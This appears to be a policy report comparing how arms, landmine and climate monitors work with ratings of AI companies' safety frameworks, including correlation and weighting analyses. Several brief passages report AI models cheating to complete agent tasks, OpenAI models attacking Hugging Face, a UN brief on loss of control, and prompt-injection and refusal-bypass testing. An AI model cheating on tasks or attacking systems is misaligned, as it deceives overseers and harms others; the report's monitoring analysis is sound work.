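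Some errors reach publication. The 2025 text lists Oman among four countries that have never reported using any of their training mines, but the table on the next page shows that Oman used 30 in 2024. The Monitor invites governments and others to send corrections, and it publishes some figures as provisional. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) covered 40 countries and warned that the figures would change. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the full count released in November was at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

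The project's greatest weakness as a neutral source is that it belongs to a campaign that wants every country to join the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it, citing regional security. A Finnish defence official would reject the campaign's position but could still use the Monitor's counts, because the 2025 edition gives detailed footnotes for its claims about stockpiles and transfers.

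A second group covers some of the same topics. Mine Action Review (2025), which Norwegian People's Aid publishes, combines official reports with statements at international meetings and other information on clearance. It published its 2025 results as provisional and planned to finalise them after the treaty's members met that December. It also publishes its criteria for scoring countries. Norwegian People's Aid clears mines itself, so it knows the work first-hand but also has an interest in how much governments spend on it.

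Official summaries of the same treaty are more reserved. A United Nations status document (2025) lists 39 countries that "have reported implementing victim assistance activities". The Landmine Monitor adds that the help available to survivors was often insufficient.

### A climate summary without laggards

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country must submit a new climate pledge every five years. These pledges are formally called nationally determined contributions, because each government decides what to promise. The secretariat of the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC) summarises them before the annual climate conference.

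The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covered 64 new pledges and presented the countries' results "taken together". It reported that 89% of the countries had economy-wide targets but did not identify the seven that lacked them. It put the group's 2035 emissions at 17% below their 2019 level, but warned against drawing global conclusions from this figure because the 64 countries produced only about 30% of global emissions.

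The next edition was much more complete. It covered 127 pledges from 154 parties, which together produce around 70% of emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an AFP report, puts the projected emissions cut by 2035 at 6%, compared with the roughly 60% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

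A year earlier the UN had estimated a 10% cut, but that estimate used models to fill in the many missing pledges and still included the United States, which has since left the agreement. The difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that governments promised less in the meantime. AI indexes have the same problem when they add companies or change their method between editions.

The UN doesn't single out governments that are late, either. At the November 2026 conference, a draft of the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) commended the 167 parties that had submitted new pledges and urged the others to do so "as soon as possible", without naming them. Anyone can work out which countries are missing from the UN's registry of pledges. The secretariat works for all these governments, so its restraint is understandable. The OECD is in a similar position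 with the Hiroshima reporting framework.

Governments also file progress reports and accept closer scrutiny of them by technical experts. According to the same draft, there were 140 first reports and 112 expert reviews. Under a similar arrangement for AI, official experts would examine each company, while the public digest would describe the companies only as a group.

### How the Climate Action Tracker rates countries

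The Climate Action Tracker, a project of the research groups Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, rates individual governments, which the UN avoids doing. Governments' pledges are hard to compare because one promises a cut that it will pay for itself, another promises a larger cut if richer countries help, and a third plans to meet part of its target by reducing emissions abroad. *CAT rating methodology* describes how the project handles these differences.

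The common measure is the level of greenhouse gas emissions that would result if a government kept its promise or fully carried out its current policies. The Tracker compares that level with two benchmarks. The first, a *modelled domestic pathway*, shows how fast emissions within a country would fall if the world limited warming to 1.5°C at the lowest total cost. The second, the country's *fair share*, is what it ought to contribute given its circumstances. A rich country's fair share may be more than it can cut at home, in which case it is supposed to pay for cuts elsewhere.

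The Tracker rates each part of a country's effort in one of five categories. For targets and policies, it also estimates how far the world would warm if every government did the same:

| Category | Warming if all countries did the same |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Within the 1.5°C limit |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
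| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

The Tracker then combines the ratings. Suppose it rates a rich country's domestic target "almost sufficient" but its fair-share target "highly insufficient", even after counting its climate finance. The average for its targets is "insufficient". If its policies are "highly insufficient", the overall result falls between "insufficient" and "highly insufficient", and the Tracker assigns the worse rating. It compares rich countries' policies with the domestic pathway, but most developing countries' policies with their fair share, because those countries need outside help to do more.

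The Tracker's main rating excludes forests and land use because those emissions vary greatly from year to year and a fire can release the carbon that trees have stored. It also excludes promises to reach net zero emissions, which the Tracker assesses separately because governments' near-term actions matter more.

When the Climate Action Tracker began in 2009, it rated targets only against fair shares. Its *Redefining climate action* explains why it added a second standard. By many definitions of fairness, some countries could keep emitting at high levels, but the world had delayed so long that every country now needed to cut emissions. Ratings from before and after the change therefore measure different things.

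The Climate Action Tracker can estimate a country's emissions even without a usable pledge. According to its *Global emissions and temperature*, the countries it assesses individually produced 81% of global emissions in 2010, excluding land use. For the rest, it either uses another research group's calculation of what the pledge means or assumes that emissions will continue on their current course. The global total therefore includes countries without usable pledges, but is less certain because of them.

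### Even a common unit leaves room for argument

The fair share is the most contested part of the method. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a methodology for specifying states' mitigation obligations*, examined the Tracker's approach from a legal point of view and judged its equity tool the best available way to divide the world's remaining carbon budget among countries. CVF-V20's *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, from a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, defines fairness differently. It concludes that most parties to the Paris Agreement are already doing their fair share, but acknowledges that this result depends on one specific framework.

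Both groups measure the same gases in the same units, so better data alone wouldn't settle the disagreement. Readers have to decide what they think is fair. The Tracker also shows the separate ratings, which helps because a country that does badly only on the fair share test may just have a different view of what its fair share is.

The Climate Action Tracker's documentation is not always up to date. According to a notice on its *Modelled domestic pathways* page, the project began using new pathways in September 2023 and has not yet described them there. Someone who tried to reproduce a recent rating from that page could get a different result.

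### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

| | Arms exports | Landmines | Climate pledges | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Treaty | Treaty | Treaty | A few laws, mainly for the largest developers |
| Usual interval | One year | One year | Five years for a new pledge | Whenever the company chooses |
| Common unit | Number or value of weapons | Number of mines, area of land | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | None |
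| Evidence from others | Trading partners' reports | Clearance teams, photographs, casualty records | Emissions data and models | Outside testers, employees, victims of incidents |

The legal difference is smaller than it appears. Thirty-six governments that the Arms Trade Treaty required to report on 2024 had filed nothing by the Monitor's cut-off date. California can at least fine a large AI developer, so the duties such laws place on companies may well be easier to enforce than the treaty.

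The lack of a common unit is a much bigger obstacle. Climate pledges are the closest match to safety frameworks, because governments also choose what to promise. But the Tracker can convert almost any climate pledge into tonnes of emissions, while nobody can convert xAI's limit on dishonest answers and OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks into a shared unit. Expected deaths might serve as one, but the frameworks don't give the probabilities needed to calculate them. For now, a digest of AI frameworks has to compare or score their wording.

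Governments withhold commercial and military information, much as companies protect trade secrets and details of their security. But a private report on arms exports still goes to more than a hundred other governments, some of which have good reason to check it. When a company sends its framework only to one regulator, the EU's AI Office, its competitors can't check it against what they know.

The Arms Trade Treaty Monitor's timetable would also be too slow for AI frameworks. Waiting a year works for arms exports because a country's 2024 exports don't change afterwards. A volume on AI frameworks published in August 2026 with the same delay would still have listed Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company had dropped six months earlier. The delay would matter less for system cards, because they describe tests a company has already run.

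Finding a second source to check a report against is harder. Monitors often can't compare a country's reported arms exports with the importing countries' reports. The public reports for 2024 contain about 500,000 exports of major weapons but only 30,000 imports, because many of the largest importers have not joined the treaty. Landmines leave physical evidence that clearance teams can find, and some failures by AI companies come to light in a similar way, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. But if a company says that it tightened its internal security before a release, there may be no outside record to compare with the claim.

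A monitor can expect AI companies to answer its questions more readily than governments do. Many governments say they lack the staff and money to reply. Meta and Google can't give that excuse, so a monitor can fairly name them if they ignore its questions.

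## Whether the assessments agree with one another

Two assessors of AI developers rank the leading companies in nearly the same order, although assessors have no common unit of measurement. SaferAI scores only the text of safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on much wider evidence. Five companies appear in both the 2026 paper by Stelling and colleagues and the Summer 2026 index.

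| | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Index score | Index rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 |

Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number between 1, for two identical orders, and −1, for exactly opposite ones. The formula is 1 − 6*S* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the last column and *n* is the number of companies:

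1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9

### Why 0.9 is weak support

Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. Only five of those correlate with a given ranking at 0.9 or better (the same order, and the four that swap one pair of neighbours), so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 4% of the time. This agreement would be fairly good evidence if the two assessments were independent.

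The assessments aren't independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute's index uses SaferAI's headings and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. The two were more closely linked in 2025, when an evidence sheet for the index (Future of Life Institute, 2025) listed criteria, weights and percentage scores in SaferAI's format, including a score of 75% for xAI on naming who is responsible for each risk. The index also takes much of its record of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, a third assessor.

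The result also depends on the edition. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10, which put xAI fourth and Meta fifth. Against the same SaferAI ranking, the squared rank differences add up to 6 and the correlation falls to 0.7. Unrelated rankings would agree that well about 12% of the time. The whole drop comes from a gap of 0.07 points between two companies with the same letter grade.

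The December edition is arguably the fairer comparison, because SaferAI scored versions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks that were still current that month. All three companies had replaced those versions by the time the Summer 2026 panel began work, so the higher correlation, with the Summer edition, is between assessments of different texts.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch disagrees with SaferAI much more sharply about Google DeepMind and Meta. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but the two percentages measure different things.

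Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also consider things like safety research and system cards, where Google DeepMind has more to show. In the text of the frameworks alone, Meta is more specific about how harm could occur and how it would monitor a model after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

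This probably accounts for most of the gap in AI Lab Watch's scores. It is a less convincing explanation for the AI Safety Index, whose panel also graded the frameworks separately and still put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C-). The panel had newer texts from both companies, so one framework may have improved more than the other. The reviewers may also have interpreted similar wording differently, or let their knowledge of the companies influence their interpretation.

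Google DeepMind has a better letter grade than Meta in all six domains of the index, so it would score higher under any choice of weights. Google DeepMind may be better at everything the panel looked at, but a lead in every domain would also be likely if a company's general reputation affected all its grades.

SaferAI's ratings of Google DeepMind and Meta have also switched order. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Between the two rounds, SaferAI stopped counting system cards and research papers, and Meta published its first framework, though Semafor describes the rounds as the same analysis. Both changes therefore contributed to Meta's rise, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

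### What happens when the weights change

SaferAI gives its four groups of criteria equal weight. This is a reasonable default, but nothing about AI risk requires the groups to be equally important. A board committee, for example, may matter more or less than a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. A simple way to test how much the weights affect the scores is to leave out one group at a time and average the other three. The table shows these averages, calculated from SaferAI's published scores, for its six highest-scoring companies and xAI.

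| | All four | Without identification | Without analysis | Without treatment | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 37% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 34% | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 27% | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 22% | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 14% | 14% | 20% | 16% |

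The last column, which leaves out governance, changes the most. Anthropic scores (26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 = 29, and OpenAI scores (32 + 28 + 38) ÷ 3 = 33. Anthropic's first place depends on governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI would overtake it if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three groups shared the rest equally. G42 falls from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which tie with each other.

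Other companies' ranks also change when parts of the rubric are left out. Microsoft rises to fourth without risk identification. xAI ranks eighth of the twelve companies on the full rubric, but it rises to fifth without risk treatment (its weakest group) and falls to ninth without risk identification or analysis.

Dropping a whole group shows which conclusions don't depend on the weights, though it is a crude test, since hardly anyone thinks governance should count for nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, at least six points ahead of third. Magic, Naver and Cohere always take the last three, although without governance the gap above them shrinks to less than two points.

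A correlation can hide such changes. If governance were excluded, SaferAI's ranking of the five companies covered by both assessments would still correlate with the Summer 2026 index's ranking at about 0.87, even though a different company would be first.

### Ranks, bands or profiles

The exact order of the twelve companies is the least reliable part of SaferAI's results, and a digest that ranked them from one to twelve would give it the most prominence. Three bands would fit the evidence better, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, Magic, Naver and Cohere at the bottom, and the other seven unranked in the middle. A digest could also print a range of ranks, such as "fifth to ninth" for xAI.

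Near the edge of a grade band, a small difference in score can change the grade. OpenAI, for example, narrowly missed a C+ in the Summer 2026 index. Assessments that use bands should also publish the underlying scores, and should set the boundaries at gaps between scores that remain when the weights change.

A profile, which gives a separate score for each subject, loses less information. It would show that Anthropic is stronger on governance and OpenAI on risk analysis, and readers could decide which matters more. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, described that site in a similar way in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, writing that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, and the answer was that they were much better than nothing or any existing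 substitute.

The reader had a point, because people look at a total first if there is one. But leaving it out won't stop a journalist from averaging the columns. It seems best to print the profile first, then the total with the range of ranks a company could have under other weights.

### Rankings of documents and tests of models

Some organisations test the models instead of assessing the documents. On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The firm sends each model harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first.

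The requests come from four public evaluations and a fifth that Artificial Analysis developed to test whether common tricks get around refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context.

A company could do well on a test of its model's answers and badly on a framework rubric, or the other way round, without either result being wrong. Z.ai, for example, has no published framework but did best on AIR-Bench, an older test of refusals. A model can also lose points on the Safety Index by refusing harmless questions, which breaks no promise in any framework. Because a framework partly covers dangers that may arrive with later models, its quality need not affect how today's model answers.

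A developer's result also depends partly on how it releases its models, as well as on how it trains them. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models on its own machines, without separate safety filters. Leaving out the filters is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can do the same.

A company's rank can also depend on which of its models is counted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures among other things how often models working as agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google DeepMind models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. A third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, more than the 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.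 Google DeepMind therefore ranks below xAI on this measure if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents it, but above xAI if either of the other two models does.

Tests of behaviour also rank models differently. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating. But iAfrica reports that two Google models were best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

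Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis aren't fully independent either. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, and Gray Swan is among the list's supporters. Both firms sort general risks under nearly the same five headings, and Nvidia also helped Gray Swan develop 12 of its tests. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't protect it from a poor result.

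A mismatch between document and behaviour is a contradiction only when the document contains a commitment about the behaviour tested. xAI's limit on dishonest answers was one, but few frameworks contain commitments that outsiders can test so directly.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two assessments differ, a monitor can change one thing at a time and see whether the difference remains.

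| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI Lab Watch credits safety research, and SaferAI doesn't | Compare only the parts that cover the same subject |
| Date | The Summer 2026 panel read newer frameworks from three companies | Score the same versions |
| Weights | OpenAI passes Anthropic if governance doesn't count | Recalculate with the same weights |
| Treatment of silence | Mistral gets an F in the index but is missing from SaferAI's results | Calculate with the missing companies left out, then with zeros |
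| Reviewer judgment | Panel members may read the same evidence differently | Have two people score the same text separately |

The comparison of five companies understates the effect of not publishing a framework, because SaferAI doesn't score companies without one. The Future of Life Institute grades four such companies: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Adding them to SaferAI's list with scores of zero would expand the comparison to nine companies and give a correlation of 0.85.

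In that longer list, the largest disagreement is about xAI rather than Meta. SaferAI's ranking would put xAI ahead of all four companies without a framework, because it has published one, but the Summer 2026 index places it below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Differences in what the assessments cover explain this better than differences in judgment, because the index's panel gave xAI a slightly better grade than those two companies for its framework and a much worse one for current harms.

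Differences in scorers' judgment are the hardest cause to isolate, and a monitor should consider them only after checking the other four causes. Wang and colleagues' two researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the White House items even though each item had only two possible scores, while SaferAI's scorers had seven. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has published a comparable figure for its scorers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gap of a few points between two companies is larger than the gap between two scorers reading the same document.

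## Whether being rated changes what companies do

Even if assessors agreed on every score, their ratings might not change what companies do. Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to improve frameworks because companies care about their reputations, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Studies of polluting firms, governments and aid agencies suggest that ratings can work this way. The record in AI is short, and it is harder to interpret because the companies faced new laws and intense competition in the same years.

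### From a published grade to a changed policy

A rating can change a company's conduct only if someone notices it, and news coverage usually draws that notice. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades other governments, and found that the press wrote more about trafficking in a country the year after the report covered it. AI companies notice their grades too. Mistral, for example, publicly disputed its last place in the Future of Life Institute's index. Kelley and Simmons treat such disputes as a sign that a rating has influence, though a company can complain about a grade without changing its conduct.

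For a rating to change what a company does, someone the company depends on also has to care about it. In Kelley and Simmons's account of how governments respond to ratings, campaigners at home use a bad grade to press politicians, officials feel embarrassed in front of their peers, and lenders or aid donors take the grade into account. An AI company depends on its researchers, business customers, investors and regulators. Researchers may be the most responsive, since they can change employers and many care about safety. But there is little public evidence that any of these groups acts on AI safety grades.

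Finally, the company has to lose less by changing than by keeping its grade. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected poor ratings to have the most effect on firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. *Board reform versus profits*, a study of corporate governance ratings, argues that firms give ratings lower priority than their established profit goals. On this reasoning, an AI company is much more likely to answer a survey or publish a whistleblowing policy than to delay a model's release for a better grade.

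### Polluters, governments and aid agencies

Chatterji and Toffel tested their idea on companies rated by KLD, an American firm that pioneered environmental and social ratings for investors. Companies with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms with cheap ways to improve. But the ratings may not have caused the difference. A company with an unusually dirty year will probably look better later whether or not anyone rates it, and firms in regulated industries may have been responding to their regulators.

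Sharkey and Bromley (2015) compared the pounds of toxic emissions each year at companies that KLD added to its ratings list between 2001 and 2004 with those at companies that stayed off it. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, being rated led companies to cut emissions whatever rating they received. Emissions also depended on how many of a company's peers KLD rated, even if KLD didn't rate the company itself. Ratings may therefore affect unrated companies too, which would make them an imperfect comparison group.

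Kelley and Simmons had the most detailed data. The State Department has published its trafficking report since 2001. The report puts governments in Tier 1 (the best), Tier 2 or Tier 3, and in 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Fewer than 10% of countries had made human trafficking a crime when the reports began, and about 70% had done so by the time of the study.

Using data from 2000 to 2011, Kelley and Simmons estimated how likely a country without such a law was to pass one in a given year. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as countries outside it. The effect also varied with the grade:

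| State Department's rating | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with an unrated country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

Kelley and Simmons suggest that Tier 1 governments acted to protect their good grade. The mild criticism of a Tier 2 rating had the weakest effect, though that estimate is also the least certain. If companies react as governments did, giving most of them a C may achieve less than setting a clear pass mark and naming the few that fall below it.

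The State Department may have criticised countries that were about to change their laws anyway. It apparently did this to Jordan, to hurry along a law that officials had long delayed, but Kelley and Simmons found no general pattern of this kind. Countries with poor ratings tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them slower to act. They were also more likely to have ratified a UN protocol that requires a law against trafficking, so Kelley and Simmons controlled for ratification. Their main results held when they excluded either the first four years of reports or the members of the European Union, which had its own rules on trafficking. They concede that their statistics can't definitively establish the cause.

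The United States also has more influence than any AI index. Since 2004 it has linked the ratings to foreign aid, although it has rarely imposed sanctions. The report appeared to have some effect even on countries that received no American aid, but those countries still had reasons to care what the American government thought. Kelley and Simmons write that indicators "do not create power out of thin air" and rely on a rater's credibility.

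The Aid Transparency Index is a closer match for an AI monitor. Publish What You Fund, a small British non-profit, uses it to rate how much aid agencies disclose about their spending. In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) used data from 2006 to 2013 to compare donors' transparency before and after the index first covered them, and drew on more than 150 interviews. They concluded that the index influenced donors, mainly through professional norms, learning within agencies and peer pressure. A small organisation without money or legal powers can therefore have some effect. But donors were also adopting a shared standard for publishing aid data then, which would have made them more transparent even without an index.

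None of these researchers could assign ratings at random. Of the three main studies, Kelley and Simmons' does the most to rule out other causes, while Honig and Weaver's interviews give the best account of how a rating influences people inside an organisation. Chatterji and Toffel's result is the easiest to explain in other ways. The two stronger studies measured changes that an organisation can make on paper, a new law in one and published data in the other, so they give less reason to expect that ratings would make AI models safer.

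### Companies that did less after a good rating

KLD's ratings had the opposite effect on charitable giving. In the early 1990s, KLD began to label companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. One of its founders hoped that companies without the label would then give more.

In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report that companies rated as generous cut their charitable giving by about a quarter, from over 2% of profits on average to about 1.5%. Companies that didn't get the rating didn't change theirs in response. The companies rated as generous had given more than the others for many years before the ratings began, so they weren't simply returning to normal after a few unusual years.

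Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want to look generous when investors expected them to maximise shareholder value. Financial analysts and institutional investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings. Even when a company's audience cares about a rating, the audience may dislike the behaviour the rater praises, so the rating may not encourage it.

AI companies could face the same problem. Anthropic, which has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, lost an important customer when the Pentagon banned it over disagreements on AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The grade didn't cause the ban, but a company in that position may not want more publicity for being the most cautious developer, even if that reputation helps it recruit researchers.

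### What AI companies did while raters graded them

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. It presumably meant that five was the highest number so far, since xAI had answered every earlier survey. The number was five again in 2026, out of nine companies instead of eight. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that the replies show "that they care".

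Companies probably care about the grade. Answering the survey takes little effort and directly raises a company's score, so one would expect companies to do that first. Answering doesn't show that a company has changed how it tests its models.

Meta's low grade can't fully explain its later improvement, because xAI got the same grade and did the opposite. In December 2025 both companies got a D, with almost the same score. By July 2026 Meta had published a new framework, answered the survey and moved up. xAI had stopped answering the survey and dropped to an F, though new indicators may explain part of its fall.

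Meta published its framework in April 2026, three months after California's law took effect. The law explains the new text at least as well as the D grade does, and other changes at Meta could explain it too. The index covers nine companies, which is too few to separate these causes statistically, whereas Kelley and Simmons had 160 countries in their main analysis.

The same difficulty applies to specific advice. In December 2025 the institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI "increase efforts to prevent AI psychosis and suicide". A family was also suing OpenAI over a suicide, and a lawsuit is a stronger reason to act than a reviewer's comment. The best evidence for a rating's effect would be a company making a change soon after a rater advised it, when no law or lawsuit demanded it.

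Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause while assessors were grading the companies, and the institute's panel accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. This suggests that competition influenced the companies more than the ratings did. It doesn't prove that ratings have no effect, because the companies might have weakened their commitments further if they hadn't been rated.

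A rating built from dozens of criteria gives a company little reason to keep any one burdensome commitment, because dropping it lowers the score only slightly. SaferAI scored Anthropic's old policy on pausing at 50%, on a criterion that counts for 3.25% of the total. If that score had fallen to zero and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would have lost about 1.6 points out of 100. Anthropic kept both its C+ and its first place in the Future of Life Institute's index after it dropped the commitment to pause.

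No AI developer appears to have said publicly that a rating led it to change a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have attributed their main revisions to competition, new laws and a need for clearer wording. The closest to such a statement is Tegmark's claim to Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may be right, but he runs the organisation that publishes the index, and he didn't name a policy that had changed.

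Governments have been more open than companies about responding to ratings. After the State Department moved Pakistan off its watch list, Pakistan's interior ministry said the old rating had been "a cause of concern" and credited its minister with the improvement. An AI company has less reason to say such a thing, since it would be admitting that its earlier policy was inadequate and crediting a critic. So a company's silence is only weak evidence that ratings don't work.

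It is also early to judge whether the ratings have changed what AI companies do. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in December 2024 and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral their failing grades in July 2026. When the State Department first moved a country to the watch list or lower, the effect became clear only after two or three years, by which time the country was about twice as likely to pass a law. A company can rewrite a framework faster than a parliament can pass a law, but a few months is still a short time to judge the effect of those grades.

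### How ratings can backfire

The easiest way to avoid breaking a promise is to make it vague. The Midas Project had a clear case against xAI because xAI had published a numerical limit on dishonest answers. A developer that had published no number would have escaped the complaint. California's fines for developers that break their own frameworks also encourage vagueness. Rubrics can counter this incentive, as SaferAI's does by scoring "we may" lower than "we will". Whether this is enough depends on whether the company fears a lower score more than a public accusation backed by a possible fine. Stelling and colleagues also allow that some discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain, so a monitor shouldn't assume that every vague sentence is an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

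Companies can also write documents to suit the rubric. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, and a company could quickly paste many of them into its framework. Kelley and Simmons note that officials are good at learning from monitoring reports what will raise their grade. The rater's definition of a good framework can then become the one everyone uses. An external reviewer of the Aid Transparency Index argues in Publish What You Fund's *The Promise – and Pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index* (2020) that the index helps to construct what it means to be "transparent".

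Raters can fairly argue that they want companies to adopt their criteria, even if only to gain points. If a company promises an annual external audit to improve its score and then holds the audit, its motive hardly matters. This argument fails when the criterion is a poor measure of safety, or when nobody checks whether the company did what it promised.

Companies may respond to bad grades by refusing to take part, as participants in the OECD's scheme warned. xAI's withdrawal from the Future of Life Institute's survey is consistent with this, although xAI hasn't given a reason and its December grade was no worse than Meta's. A company ranked last may think it has nothing to lose by not answering. But the Institute graded the companies that didn't answer anyway, and at least one that hadn't answered in December answered the next survey. When companies don't answer, the information lost is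 mainly on subjects such as whistleblowing, about which they publish little.

The last danger is that a company earns a good reputation for commitments that exist only on paper. Something like this happened with aid, where Oxford Policy Management's *Evaluating aid transparency* found that even agencies in the top ten of the Aid Transparency Index had no consistent, systematic focus on informing people in recipient countries. Few people used the published data, and those who did used it more often to check other sources than to press for change. Kelley and Simmons' results have a similar limit, because a government can pass a law against trafficking and then fail to enforce it.

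A high score for an AI framework can be abused in the same way, because it covers only what the company promises. Written commitments still have some value. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, outsiders could object only because the company had published it. A rater can reduce the undeserved credit by describing the result as a score for the document, and by not calling a company "safe" without checking its conduct.

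## How a body without powers could do this work

Publishing a regular digest of AI safety frameworks takes staff, steady money and enough standing that companies answer letters. Several existing organisations could provide these. Two already summarise AI research for governments and have written about company frameworks.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) must publish an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military, and may add shorter briefs. It can inform policy but may not prescribe it. Members first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and published a preliminary report on July 1.

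On September 21 the panel released its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. It published an unedited version so that world leaders meeting in New York that week could read it, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

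The July report covers frameworks only briefly. The panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that developers set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. It also counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and finds little evidence about how well they work. The panel lists the effectiveness of these instruments as a possible subject for a later brief, where a comparison of frameworks would fit well.

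The panel would first need a dated copy of each version of a framework. Its reference list dates Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to 2025 and links to the policy's web page. Anthropic had already replaced the 2025 text in February 2026, so a reader who follows the link finds a different document.

The panel has strong formal independence. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, the UN does not review their findings, and staff answer to the panel on the content they help draft. But one member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. As one of 40 members, she can't control the text, but she should stay out of any comparison that includes her employer.

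A bigger problem is how the panel reaches agreement. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule is sensible for summarising research, but it could remove the most useful entries if applied to frameworks, because careful readers disagree about, for example, whether Google DeepMind has promised to pause at all.

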